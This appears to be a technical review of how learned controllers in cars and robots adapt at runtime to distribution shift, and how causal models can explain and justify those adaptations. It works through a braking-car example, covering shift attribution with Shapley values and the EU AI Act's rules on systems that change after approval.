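# Causal explanations for the runtime adaptation of autonomous systems under distribution shift

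## What happens when a learned controller meets conditions it was not trained for?

A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions using what it learned from data or by trial and error, not rules an engineer wrote. Such controllers drive cars and move four-legged robots and robot arms. Their training covers a limited range of weather, loads, surfaces and sensor faults, and nothing guarantees that they will behave sensibly outside it. Engineers have therefore built systems capable of runtime adaptation, which means changing their own behaviour, parameters or configuration while they operate. A causal explanation of such an adaptation identifies what changed in the world, why the old behaviour would have failed and why the new one should work.

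A car's learned speed controller, trained mostly on dry roads with good tyres, might begin to brake too late for different reasons. The season may be rainier, so the controller's existing tendency to brake late on wet roads shows up more often. Or the tyres may have worn, so stops that used to succeed now fail. A log that counts late stops looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the roads are wetter, the car should brake earlier in the wet, which the controller can learn from more wet-road driving. Worn tyres call for lower speeds until a mechanic replaces them, because a controller that learns to brake earlier instead will hide a fault that keeps getting worse.

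### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of a controller's training and those of its use. For reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make the idea precise by splitting one step of interaction into the parts that generate it. The world is in a state s, the sensors deliver an observation o, the controller issues an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward r follows:

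p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor has its own generating function, and a shift occurs only if at least one of these functions changes. For example, when obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, every observation differs from the last without any shift. A shift occurs if the obstacles start to move at random.

A shift in sensing alters p(o | s), for example when someone knocks the camera or a joint sensor acquires an offset. A shift in dynamics alters p(s′ | s, a), so that the same brake command at the same speed slows the car less. A shift in the task changes the reward, for instance because passengers want gentler stops. Task changes seldom occur alone, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, notes that moving a goal or an object may alter the dynamics as well as the feedback. Shifts can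 also occur in the conditions at the start of an episode and in the way the hardware runs the controller, for example at lower numerical precision.

Worn tyres are a shift in dynamics. Wetter roads are a shift in starting conditions, the category in which Wibowo and colleagues place a driving simulator's weather settings. This classification holds only if the state includes wetness. Otherwise, a wet road also looks like a change in dynamics.

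The distinctions matter because robustness to one kind of shift carries over poorly to another. In published results that the same paper reanalyses, a simulated running robot earned a return of 5,751 undisturbed, 901 with random noise on its observations, and 3,790 with noise of the same standard deviation on its actions. Noise of the same standard deviation need not be equally severe in both places, so a reversal in the ranking of two methods is better evidence. On a set of manipulation tasks with large colour changes, a training method called PIE-G succeeded in 60% of trials and a rival, SGQN, in 32%. With large changes of camera view, PIE-G succeeded in 16% and SGQN in 51%.

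A shift can also be undetectable from a robot's initial observations. Suppose a robot starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera reports the side correctly. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The robot observes "left" with probability 0.7 both times, although the functions that generate its starting side and its camera image have both changed. It can detect the mirroring only by moving. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of identifying an unknown source of shift, which has its own literature.

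### Kinds of runtime adaptation

One approach infers the hidden conditions from the robot's recent motion. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the classic example, Rapid Motor Adaptation, for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. In simulation, an encoder network compressed 17 numbers describing the robot's body and surroundings, including friction, payload and motor strength, into eight. The controller learned to walk with these eight numbers as an extra input. Because a real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, a second network learned, still in simulation, to predict the eight from the last half second of movements and commands. On the robot, this network updates its estimate ten times a second, while the controller acts a hundred times a second.

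In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs with the adaptation module, 52.1% without it, and 76.2% when the controller received the true eight numbers. A variant that estimated the 17 physical quantities directly succeeded in 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that explicit estimation is difficult and unnecessary. They argue that the eight numbers need not match the "ground truth" as long as they lead to the right action, and that there is no need to distinguish physical causes that have the same effect on the motion. When the real robot stepped onto an oily sheet, two of the eight numbers changed and stayed changed while the ground was slippery. These changes are a trace of the event, but nothing in the training tied either number to friction.

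Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Are Not Executions*, applied the approach to driving, in a case close to the late-braking car. Their planner uses a learned model of the world to predict the outcome of each candidate trajectory, then picks the best. If a new low-level controller or altered vehicle dynamics makes the car follow the same plan differently, the predictions are wrong. Their add-on compares planned with executed trajectories, condenses the differences into a code and uses it to correct the predictions, while the planner itself stays frozen. Across ten unfamiliar low-level controllers, the mean score on a driving benchmark rose from 87.98 to 88.59; human drivers reach 94.8. In scenes where the frozen planner had scored below 80, the mean rose from 32.0 to 46.1. Selecting scenes where the frozen planner did badly makes any alternative look better, so the fairer comparison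 is with a similar add-on that had no information about the low-level controller, which reached 35.2. The code has no controller labels or explicit dynamics parameters, so it can reflect sluggish steering, but no part of it specifically represents sluggish steering.

Other engineers leave the trained controller unchanged and add a limited correction to its output. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) add a term of capped size to the frozen controller's action at each moment. A small learner adjusts this term online from the gap between intended and actual motion. A gate damps any part of the correction that opposes the frozen controller's command, and raises the correction's weight when performance drops. On a simulated four-legged robot whose mass rose by 15% mid-run, the correction cut the time to regain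 half of the lost reward from 1,950 steps to 168. After friction rose to 2.1 times its old value, the corrected controller regained half of the lost reward in 189 steps, while the frozen controller failed to do so within 4,500.

The corrected robot had more difficulty with weakened motors, taking 3,962 steps to recover and settling at 67% of its earlier reward, compared with 43% for the frozen controller. Two classical adaptive-control methods reached the halfway mark sooner but settled lower. On a physical robot arm with scaled-down actuation, mean recovery time fell from 498 steps to 401 over ten trials, but the standard deviations were 244 and 186, so the hardware gain is tentative. Both the frozen and corrected controllers failed under the most severe motor shift in simulation. The method neither receives nor produces information about what shifted.

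Online fine-tuning goes further by changing the controller's own parameters during operation. In *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026) first trained recurrent networks, which have an internal memory, to imitate human driving, then updated them from the reward after every time step. They created a shift by adding a fixed offset to the steering angle (0.2 radians in a racing simulation). The scores and their spread were as follows:

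| Network type | Before the shift | With the offset | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LrcSSM | −362.68 ± 243.39 | −390.99 ± 164.79 | −87.98 ± 440.85 |
| LRU | 180.92 ± 399.34 | −290.46 ± 433.17 | −116.04 ± 9.81 |
| CT-RNN | −229.50 ± 315.11 | −422.73 ± 390.61 | 143.16 ± 502.11 |

Every mean rose after fine-tuning, but the spreads are about as large as the gains. Two of the networks also finished above their score from before the shift, so some of the gain is probably ordinary improvement at a task they had not fully learned. On a real one-tenth-scale car with an offset of 0.1 radians, the reward per lap fell in one run from 1,901 to −4,854 and recovered at best to −1,708. In a second run it fell from 2,418 to −2,376 and recovered to −1,064. In a third, where sunlight also disturbed the camera, it fell from 1,779 to −1,307 and recovered to −938. The rewards after recovery were still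 far below the initial ones, although the paper's text describes a return to comparable levels.

Fine-tuning of that sort needs a reward signal in the field, but the method in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) does not. It trains several networks on the same task and hides a different random part of the sensor data from each. Each network outputs an action and a variance, and a fusion rule combines the actions, giving more weight to the more confident networks. After each step, the networks are trained toward the fused action, with larger updates for those that had less weight in it. In simulation, an offset on one joint sensor stopped a four-legged walker entirely. Ensembles whose members received 50% or 70% of the sensor data recovered close to their original performance over 100 episodes of fine-tuning,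 while an ensemble with full data did not. Recovery from a dead sensor was only partial. The method assumes that networks relying on a faulty sensor become less confident. If they do, the pattern of confidence across the ensemble indicates which sensor is faulty, but the algorithm uses that pattern only to weight the networks, not to diagnose the fault.

The oldest of these approaches is to stop relying on the learned controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an architecture in which a high-performance controller without safety guarantees runs beside a simple safe controller, and a monitor decides which one commands the machine. The safe controller typically halts the system or performs basic manoeuvres using classical control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module also hands control back once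 the system is safe and stable. The safety guarantee depends on the fallback controller, which according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) must be simple and verified but need not match the learned controller's abilities. The monitor switches to the fallback when the system's state meets a safety condition, such as too little distance left to stop, and the switch is correct regardless of why so little distance is left.

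Any of these methods might stop the late-braking car in time, whether the cause is a wet road or worn tyres. A half-second record of weak deceleration could produce the same hidden code in both cases, a bounded correction would press the brake harder in both, and a fallback would take over in both. This helps avoid a collision because the car can respond without waiting for a diagnosis. However, the adaptation leaves no explanation of the weak braking that a mechanic or an investigator could check.

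### The monitor, analyse, plan, execute loop

Research on self-adaptive software gives adaptation a more explicit structure. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) divides a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the job, and a managing system, which adjusts it through a feedback loop. The loop is called MAPE-K because its four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) share a store of knowledge. In the braking car, the monitoring step would record speed, brake pressure and deceleration. The analysis step would find that stopping distances were longer than expected. The planning step might select a lower speed limit, which the execution step would pass to the speed controller. The knowledge store would hold the expected distances, the age of the tyres and the record of earlier adaptations.

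Implementations differ in how strictly they separate the steps. In *ROSA* (2025), a framework for robots, the four components communicate only by reading from and writing to a central knowledge base, which contains everything the adaptation logic needs. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) runs the whole loop inside the vehicle's control cycle. This makes the design less modular, but a separate manager would be too slow on cheap hardware. *UAMTERS* (2026) describes an extension, MAPLE-K, which adds a component that checks a planned action for safety and performance before the robot carries it out.

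The loop's analysis step is the obvious place for a diagnosis, but the loop does not require one. Analysis usually means detecting a deviation from expected behaviour and deciding whether to adapt. Detecting that stopping distances are too long is enough to justify a lower speed limit, but it does not show whether the cause is the tyres or the weather. To distinguish between them, the system needs a causal model in its knowledge store.

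### Causal terms for the braking car

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. A small one, with invented numbers, covers the braking car at 20 metres per second:

- wetness W comes from the weather, and tread depth T from the history of the tyres;
- grip G = f(W, T), a friction coefficient;
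- stopping distance S = 20² / (2 × 9.81 × G), in metres;
- the controller starts to brake 35 metres before an obstacle, and the car overshoots if S is greater than 35.

Suppose a car with good tyres has a grip of 0.8 on a dry road, 0.65 on a damp one and 0.5 on a wet one. It then stops in about 25, 31 and 41 metres respectively, so it overshoots only on the wet road. If worn tyres lower the grip on the damp road to 0.5, the car needs about 41 metres there too, and we cannot tell from the stopping distance alone whether the road is wet and the tyres are good or the road is damp and the tyres are worn.

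A mechanism is the equation, or the conditional distribution, that produces one variable from its direct causes. A rainy season changes the mechanism behind W but not the one behind G. Wear changes T, but in a model that omits tread, it appears as a change in the mechanism behind grip, because the same wetness now produces less grip. What counts as the part that changed therefore depends partly on which variables the modeller included.

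An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, overriding its usual causes. Fitting new tyres is an intervention on T, written do(T = new). This differs from looking up cars that happen to have new tyres. If a fleet changes its tyres every autumn, when the rain begins, its records may show more late stops on new tyres than on old ones, even though new tyres shorten every stop on a damp road.

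A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Suppose the car overshot by 6 metres last Tuesday evening, on a damp road with worn tyres. To find out what would have happened with good tyres, we keep that evening's speed, dampness and other background factors, change only the tread, and recompute. Grip becomes 0.65, and the car stops in 31 metres, with about 4 to spare.

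General causation concerns tendencies, such as worn tyres lengthening stops on damp roads. Whether worn tyres caused Tuesday's overshoot is a question of actual causation, which concerns single events and needs its own formal definition. The general claim can be true even if worn tyres did not cause the overshoot, for instance if the tyres were worn but the road was dry and the camera detected the obstacle too late for any tyre to help.

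## What must an explanation of an adaptation establish, and for whom?

Suppose the car with worn tyres responds to its overshoot by lowering its own top speed from 20 to 18 metres per second. Someone who asks why may want to know what triggered the change, or whether the change was right. A full justification covers both and makes four claims:

- a named mechanism changed: the same damp road now gives the car less grip, because the tyres are worn;
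- the old behaviour would have violated a requirement under that change: at 20 metres per second, the car would have overshot;
- the new behaviour will meet the requirement: at 18 metres per second, the car will stop in time;
- the alternatives that the system rejected, such as braking earlier or pulling over, were worse.

### The evidence behind each claim

To show that a mechanism changed, we have to compare two periods. A car without a tread sensor needs records of stops at the same wetness from before and after the suspected change, and these must show a drop in grip. The drop does not prove that the tyres changed, because a polished road surface could also cause it. A mechanic can find out which is responsible by measuring the tread with a gauge, or the car can make a test stop on a surface of known grip.

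The claim about the old behaviour is a counterfactual when it concerns a particular stop. Say the car, now limited to 18 metres per second, stops safely on Wednesday in 33 metres. At 20 metres per second, on the same road and tyres, it would have needed 41 metres and overshot. Nobody observed that longer stop, so the evidence must come from a model of the car and a copy of the old controller. The copy is needed because a learned controller might have slowed down or braked earlier by itself once the deceleration weakened. Last Tuesday's real overshoot is a useful check on the model.

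To claim that the new behaviour will work is to predict what happens if the system sets the speed to 18 metres per second and changes nothing else. With a grip of 0.5, the car stops from that speed in 33 metres, with 2 metres to spare. The same speed would also be safe for good tyres on a wet road, where grip is also 0.5. But suppose that worn tyres on a wet road have a grip of only 0.4. The car then needs 41 metres to stop from 18 metres per second, so it overshoots again. If the system had attributed the weak braking to rain, it would have no reason to slow down further when rain arrives. If it had attributed the weak braking to the tyres, it could plan to drop to 16 metres per second, from which the car stops in 33 metres. A correct diagnosis can therefore matter when conditions next change, even if it doesn't affect the immediate remedy.

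Comparing alternatives requires predicting the result of several interventions. If the car started braking 45 metres before an obstacle, it could keep its old speed and stop with 4 metres to spare, provided the camera can detect obstacles that far away. Pulling over would prevent another overshoot but leave the passengers beside moving traffic. The lower speed makes the trip take about 11% longer. A causal model can predict these outcomes, but it cannot determine how many minutes of extra travel time a metre of stopping margin is worth. Someone has to decide that, and the justification should state the decision.

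### Why a list of influential inputs is not enough

Many tools for explaining neural networks rank inputs by their influence on the output. LIME perturbs the inputs around one decision and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. SHAP uses Shapley values, which divide the output among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. For the braking car, such a tool might credit measured deceleration with most of the decision to slow down, and camera brightness with a little.

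A ranking like this describes how the controller turns inputs into an output, but whether the car would have overshot at its old speed depends on the tyres and the road. Two cars could have identical controllers and sensor readings. One has worn tyres and a grip of 0.5, so it would have needed 41 metres to stop from its old speed. The other has good tyres on a dry road and would have stopped in 25 metres, but its deceleration sensor reads too low. Any ranking of inputs would be the same for both cars, although only the first needed to slow down. The ranking also cannot show that 18 metres per second is slow enough, because it contains no stopping distances.

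An engineer can still use such a list to decide where to look. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) are stricter in their systematic review, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*. They exclude every method based on LIME or SHAP from their category of self-explaining systems, because a ranking of features is not yet an explanation. Similarly, they note that software may highlight the pixels in a medical image that mattered most for a diagnosis, but a professional still has to work out how those pixels relate to the diagnosis. Their exclusion, unlike the example of the two cars, depends partly on how they define an explanation.

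Explanations can reasonably be much simpler when a person only needs a warning. From 20 metres per second with a grip of 0.5, the car stops in about four seconds, which is too short for anyone to consider four claims. In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) give the example of a car that announces it will soon slow down because the road ahead is in poor condition, which is enough warning for a passenger to hold on. Beyer and colleagues note that a constant stream of explanations may also lead users to overlook important ones.

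A short warning still has to be true. "Slippery road" would be misleading if worn tyres were the cause, and the owner might put off a visit to the garage. "Reduced grip, slowing down" is also short, and it is correct whether the cause is the road or the tyres.

### Explaining a decision and showing that it was right

In the car with the faulty sensor, an accurate explanation of the adaptation would be that the sensor read too low, so the software estimated that grip was poor and the planner cut the speed. This explanation is good even though the decision was bad, since it identifies what caused the lower speed and shows that the lower speed was unnecessary. Such an explanation is often more useful than a justification because a mechanic can use it to trace the problem to the sensor.

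A report can also justify an adaptation but misstate its cause. If the same faulty sensor slows the car when the road happens to be icy, a report that cites the ice would justify the lower speed, but the sensor would stay in service. Blumreiter and colleagues mention research on rationalisations, which are reasons a person might give in a similar situation and need not reflect how the system reached its decision. When a car leaves the highway, for example, a passenger would find a traffic jam, an empty tank or arrival at the destination plausible, whichever was the actual reason.

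The outcome of a decision does not show whether it was right. If a car slows to 18 metres per second on sound evidence and then overshoots on a patch of oil that no sensor could have detected, its choice of speed was still reasonable. To judge the decision fairly, we need to know what evidence the system had at the time, separately from what happened next.

*Explainable Self-Learning Self-Adaptive Systems* (Klös, 2019) proposes keeping such a record. Each adaptation rule has a condition, an action and an expected effect with a time attached. For the car, the expected effect might be that each of the next ten stops takes less than 35 metres. Whenever the system applies a rule, it stores the violated goal, the state of the system and its environment, the chosen rule, and the expected and observed effects. If the two effects differ, the software can replace the rule with more specific ones for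 different contexts.

The system can also learn new rules by trying them in a model of itself and its surroundings. Klös wants the record to show why learning was necessary, how the system arrived at the result and what it assumed. Because the model keeps changing, the system should save the version it used. These records would document the expected benefit of an adaptation well and let people check it later. They would be weaker on the cause, because a violated goal and a list of sensor values do not establish which mechanism changed. The record also omits the rules the system rejected, although for learned rules it includes the function that scored the candidates. Klös did not test whether people can use the records, and considers them clear enough for software engineers but not necessarily for anyone else.

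### Who needs an explanation, and when

People ask about the same adaptation because they have different decisions to make:

| Person | Decision | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Whether to hold on or worry | The car is slowing because grip is low | Immediately |
| Fleet operator | Whether to keep the car in service | Whether the problem is the car or the road, and in what conditions the new speed is safe | Within minutes |
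| Engineer | What to repair or redesign | The data, the possible causes, the predictions and the rejected alternatives | After the trip |
| Investigator | What caused a collision, and whether the adaptation was reasonable | What the system recorded then, and what would have happened otherwise | Weeks or months later |

The operator needs to know the cause because it determines how many cars need attention. If the road is slippery, every car in the area should slow down, but if one car's tyres are worn, only that car should go to the garage. Controllers that fine-tune themselves are harder to investigate. After a month of updates, the network in the car is no longer the one that made the decision, and the investigator can't rerun the old behaviour unless the system saved a copy.

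The timing in the table roughly follows Beyer and colleagues' distinction between explanations in real time, those shortly after an action, and forensic explanations that may require long analysis. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a report from a research seminar, also includes lawyers and other cooperating systems among those who might request an explanation. For instance, a car could warn the cars behind it about low grip. The warning would help them if the road were the cause, but would slow them down unnecessarily if the cause were the first car's tyres.

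### The MAB-EX loop

Blumreiter and colleagues designed MAB-EX, a general framework for producing explanations at runtime, named for its four steps: monitor, analyse, build and explain. Its structure is based on the feedback loop of self-adaptive systems, but the last two steps build and deliver an explanation instead of planning and executing a change. Engineers can add it to an existing system, whether or not that system adapts itself.

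The monitoring step collects sensor data and the controller's commands, and possibly earlier explanations and the user's reactions to them. The analysis step decides whether someone needs an explanation, either because a person has asked or because the system's behaviour differs from before. To build the explanation, the software searches an explanation model, which represents causal relations between events and the system's reactions, for possible causes of the behaviour. The last step puts the result into a form that suits the recipient, using a separate model of that person's preferences and knowledge. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) points out that building an explanation separately from presenting it lets the system give different people different explanations. In the braking example, a single finding about grip could become a short warning for the passenger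 and a detailed file for the engineer.

Blumreiter and colleagues illustrate the loop with a car that must stop at roadworks although the road ahead looks clear. An automatic controller has refused it entry because another car is coming through the narrow section and an emergency vehicle has registered on the far side. They sketch two ways to explain this to the driver. One is a hand-built tree that starts from "vehicle stops" and branches into possible reasons. Each branch has a sentence and a condition the software can check, and deeper branches give more detail.

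The other uses executable scenarios, which are formal rules that the developer annotates with reasons. One such rule refuses entry while cars are passing from the opposite direction. Because the software can run the scenarios forward, it can also answer questions about what would happen next. Developers can also use the scenarios as the control software, so that the explanation comes from the same rules that produced the behaviour. A learned controller has no such rules to annotate, so its explanation model would have to be a separate approximation.

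The roadworks example involves neither a learned controller nor a distribution shift, and adding them would be hard. Blumreiter and colleagues acknowledge that the tree covers only events and reasons that its designers foresaw. If sudden extreme weather triggers an emergency manoeuvre that is missing from the explanation model, the system cannot explain the manoeuvre until an expert or a learning algorithm updates the model. Yet explanations of adaptations matter most in unforeseen conditions. A tree could also give a wrong explanation. For example, if its designers attached the sentence "the road is wet" to any grip estimate below 0.55, the system would give that explanation even when worn tyres had reduced the grip on a dry road.

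### How far self-explaining systems have come

Beyer and colleagues searched four digital libraries in April 2025, found 507 publications and kept 105 after screening. They define self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. Only 24 of the studies met that definition, even with somewhat generous classification. They conclude that most of the field is still conceptual.

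The review grades its 24 entries from 0 to 5. At Level 1, an explanation exists and someone can retrieve it. A Level 2 system recognises by itself that its behaviour needs explaining, and then explains it. Level 3 adds explanations for different audiences, Level 4 adds interaction or self-improvement, and a Level 5 system could explain all of its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone concerned. No working system exceeds Level 2. In the review's table, five systems are at Level 2 and eight at Level 1, while the other eleven entries are theories or concepts with only intended levels. MAB-EX is one of the concepts, and its intended level is 4 in the review's text but 3 in the table.

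Two of the five systems at Level 2 concern driving. Ziesche and colleagues used a neural network to detect anomalies in a model car's behaviour and assign each one to a cause it had learned. This addresses what went wrong, as long as the cause is among those learned. Kridalukmana and colleagues built a causal Bayesian network, a graph of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to generate explanations when certain events occurred in a driving simulator. As Beyer and colleagues describe them, neither system shows that a new behaviour will meet a requirement or that the alternatives were worse.

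It is also hard to tell which of the 24 explains best, because the field has no accepted standard of evaluation. Researchers choose measures that suit their own system, such as accuracy, readability or usefulness to people. None of the self-explaining systems had been tested for robustness, meaning whether their explanations stay stable. Showing that the old behaviour would have failed on a given occasion requires a counterfactual, but only three of the 105 studies name counterfactual explanations as future work, and none of those three is among the 24.

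The review's search required terms such as "self-explainable" or "self-diagnosis", so it probably missed relevant work on shift diagnosis and failure analysis that uses other terms. Under its definition, an explanation has to include the important features, at least one reason and the steps that shaped the behaviour, but it does not have to show that the behaviour was right. A car that slowed down unnecessarily could therefore still reach Level 2 by explaining why, truthfully and without being asked.

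### What the law asks of systems that change after approval

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to put them through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. If a system later changes its own behaviour, that assessment covered only the earlier version. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, however, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* explains that this exception covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, provided the assessment also examined those changes.

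The provider therefore has to do much of the justification before the system goes into use. If this rule applied to the braking car, its maker could document that the car will choose a top speed between 16 and 20 metres per second according to its estimate of grip, and test that whole range. A capped correction, like the one Jayasinghe and colleagues added to a frozen controller, would also be fairly easy to describe in advance. A network that updates its parameters after every time step would be much harder to describe, because the provider would have to bound how the network might change. Article 43 does not require the system to identify what changed in the world on a particular occasion.

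The main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections on classification, requirements and providers' duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. It did not postpone the section containing Article 43, but the requirements that an assessment has to check start on those later dates. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

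Whether Article 43 reaches a particular robot depends on which product law covers it. The same regulation moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's technical requirements and a list of its other articles, on matters such as quality management and incident reporting. Article 43 is not on that list, so it remains unclear how the machinery rules will treat a robot that keeps learning. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components. *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*, which is guidance for developers from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), already treats explainability as a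 basic part of trustworthy machine learning.

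## How can a system find out which part of its world has changed?

To justify an adaptation, a system has to identify the mechanism that changed. Suppose the car's log shows late braking in 7.5% of stops in spring and 32.5% in autumn. Wetter roads, worn tyres or both could be the cause. A causal model helps because it splits the data into parts that can change separately.

### One mechanism per variable

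If we have a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, we can write the joint distribution of the variables as a product with one factor for each:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) · … · P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Xⱼ, and each factor is one mechanism. For wetness W and late braking L, the product is P(W) · P(L | W). The first factor is the share of stops on wet roads. The second is the chance of late braking on a wet road and on a dry one, which depends on the tyres, the brakes and the controller.

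In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) treat each factor as an autonomous physical mechanism, so one can change while the others stay the same. A distribution shift then consists of replacing some old factors with new ones.

The change is easier still to find if the shift replaces only a few mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) formalizes a weak version of this assumption, in which at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not. The assumption is plausible if a change in one mechanism gives no information about the others. It could fail if a collision both bends the steering and knocks the camera out of alignment.

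Suppose that only the weather changes, and the share of stops made on wet roads, P(W), rises from 10% to 50%. The car still brakes late in 30% of stops on wet roads and 5% on dry ones, so P(L | W), the probability of late braking given the road condition, is unchanged. But the car's overall rate of late braking rises from 7.5% to 17.5%, and the share of late stops that happen on wet roads rises from 40% to 86%. Either increase could be mistaken for a problem with the car.

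This works because the factors follow the causal direction. If we had written the same distribution as P(L) · P(W | L), both factors would have changed even though only one mechanism did. Perry and colleagues prove that, for any two variables, a change in either true mechanism alters both factors of the reversed product unless effects happen to cancel exactly.

To test whether a mechanism has changed, Budhathoki and colleagues pool the data from both periods, label each record with its period and check whether a variable still depends on the label given the variable's direct causes. For the car, the test is whether late braking on equally wet roads is more common in autumn than in spring. If the test finds no difference, they set that mechanism's contribution to zero. Without this step, random variation between samples would make every mechanism appear to have changed a little.

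The test needs enough data. Suppose the true rate of late braking on wet roads doubles, from 30% to 60%. With 100 stops in each period, the spring log would have about ten wet stops, three of them late, compared with 30 late stops out of 50 in autumn. A standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.08, so we could not rule out chance at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 stops in each period and the same proportions, the p-value would be far below 0.05.

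### Dividing the blame between weather and tyres

Now let both mechanisms change. Wet roads rise from 10% to 50% of stops, tyre wear raises late braking on wet roads from 30% to 60%, and late braking on dry roads stays at 5%. These invented figures reproduce the rise of 25 percentage points in the car's log. We can calculate the rate of late braking for every combination of old and new mechanisms, including two that never occurred:

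| Weather | Tyres | Late braking |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Good | 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5% |
| Autumn | Good | 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% |
| Spring | Worn | 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5% |
| Autumn | Worn | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5% |

If we change the weather first, it adds 10 points and the tyres then add 15. If we change the tyres first, they add 3 points and the weather then adds 22. Budhathoki and colleagues remove the dependence on order with Shapley values. Let v(T) be the change in the outcome when only the mechanisms in the set T take their new form. The contribution of mechanism j, out of n, is

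φⱼ = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! · [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out j. With two mechanisms, this is the plain average of the two orders. The weather gets (10 + 22) / 2 = 16 points and the tyres get (3 + 15) / 2 = 9. The contributions always add up to the total change, and a mechanism that did not change gets zero. The number of combinations doubles with each extra mechanism, so large models need approximations.

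The order matters because each change worsens the effect of the other. The weather alone would have added 10 points and the tyres alone 3, which leaves 12 points that arise only when the tyres are worn and the road is wet. The Shapley value assigns half of these to each change. This equal split is a convention, and no measurement of the car could show that 6 of the 12 points are due to the tyres.

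Reporting "16 points from weather, 9 from tyres" could therefore mislead someone choosing a remedy. New tyres would cut late braking this autumn by 15 points, from 32.5% to 17.5%, and a return to spring weather would cut it by 22. These reductions add up to 37 points, more than the original 25-point rise, because each includes the 12 points that arise only when both causes are present. An engineer should see the four rates in the table, which do not depend on the order in which the causes are considered.

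The choice of measure also affects the result. To explain a change in the whole joint distribution, Budhathoki and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the old distribution fits the new data. It splits into one term per mechanism, regardless of the order in which the mechanisms are considered. For the car, the weather would account for 84% of the divergence, compared with 64% of the rise in late braking. The divergence measures how unusual the new data are, so a large but harmless change can dominate it.

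Janzing and Blöbaum, who helped to devise the Shapley method, have since questioned the averaging. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) study changes in the revenue of online sellers, where price affects the number of units sold. They argue that when the variables have only one possible causal order, a Shapley value averages over orders that could not happen. Their alternative changes the causes first, then attributes to a variable's own mechanism the difference between the new outcome and what the old relationship predicts from the new causes. For the car, this gives the tyres 32.5 − 17.5 = 15 points and the weather 10, which reverses the Shapley ranking.

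In their simulations, the ordered method came closest to the true contributions when both mechanisms changed, and the two causal methods agreed when only one did. But the simulations defined the true contributions by the same causal order, which favours the ordered method. The objection is also less convincing for the car. On any one stop, the road is wet before the car brakes late, but the tyres may well have worn out in August, before the rain came, so "tyres first" is a possible history.

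### How well the attribution works

Budhathoki and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems of two to five variables, in which the last variable was the sum of the others plus noise. Some of the variables shifted by between 1 and 5 units. With 500 observations and a linear model, which was the correct form, the total difference between the estimated and true contributions averaged 0.29. Gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible model, did worse but improved with more data. They also applied the method to the income gap between men and women in 30,718 records from the 1994 US census. It attributed most of the gap to the mechanism that links education to occupation, but this could not be checked because the true contributions were unknown.

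Zhou and colleagues found the Shapley method unreliable with only 30 observations, even with the correct graph, and it failed when they reversed or left out arrows in the graph. With 34 variables and a year of daily data, one estimate took minutes, and confidence intervals took more than ten. That is fast enough for a fleet operator but too slow for a car in traffic. Their method analysed a system of more than 130 business metrics in 1.6 seconds, about 400 times faster than the Shapley method. However, most of those metrics follow from one another by definition, as revenue follows from price and units sold, and few of a robot's variables are related in this way.

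### Which change hurt the model?

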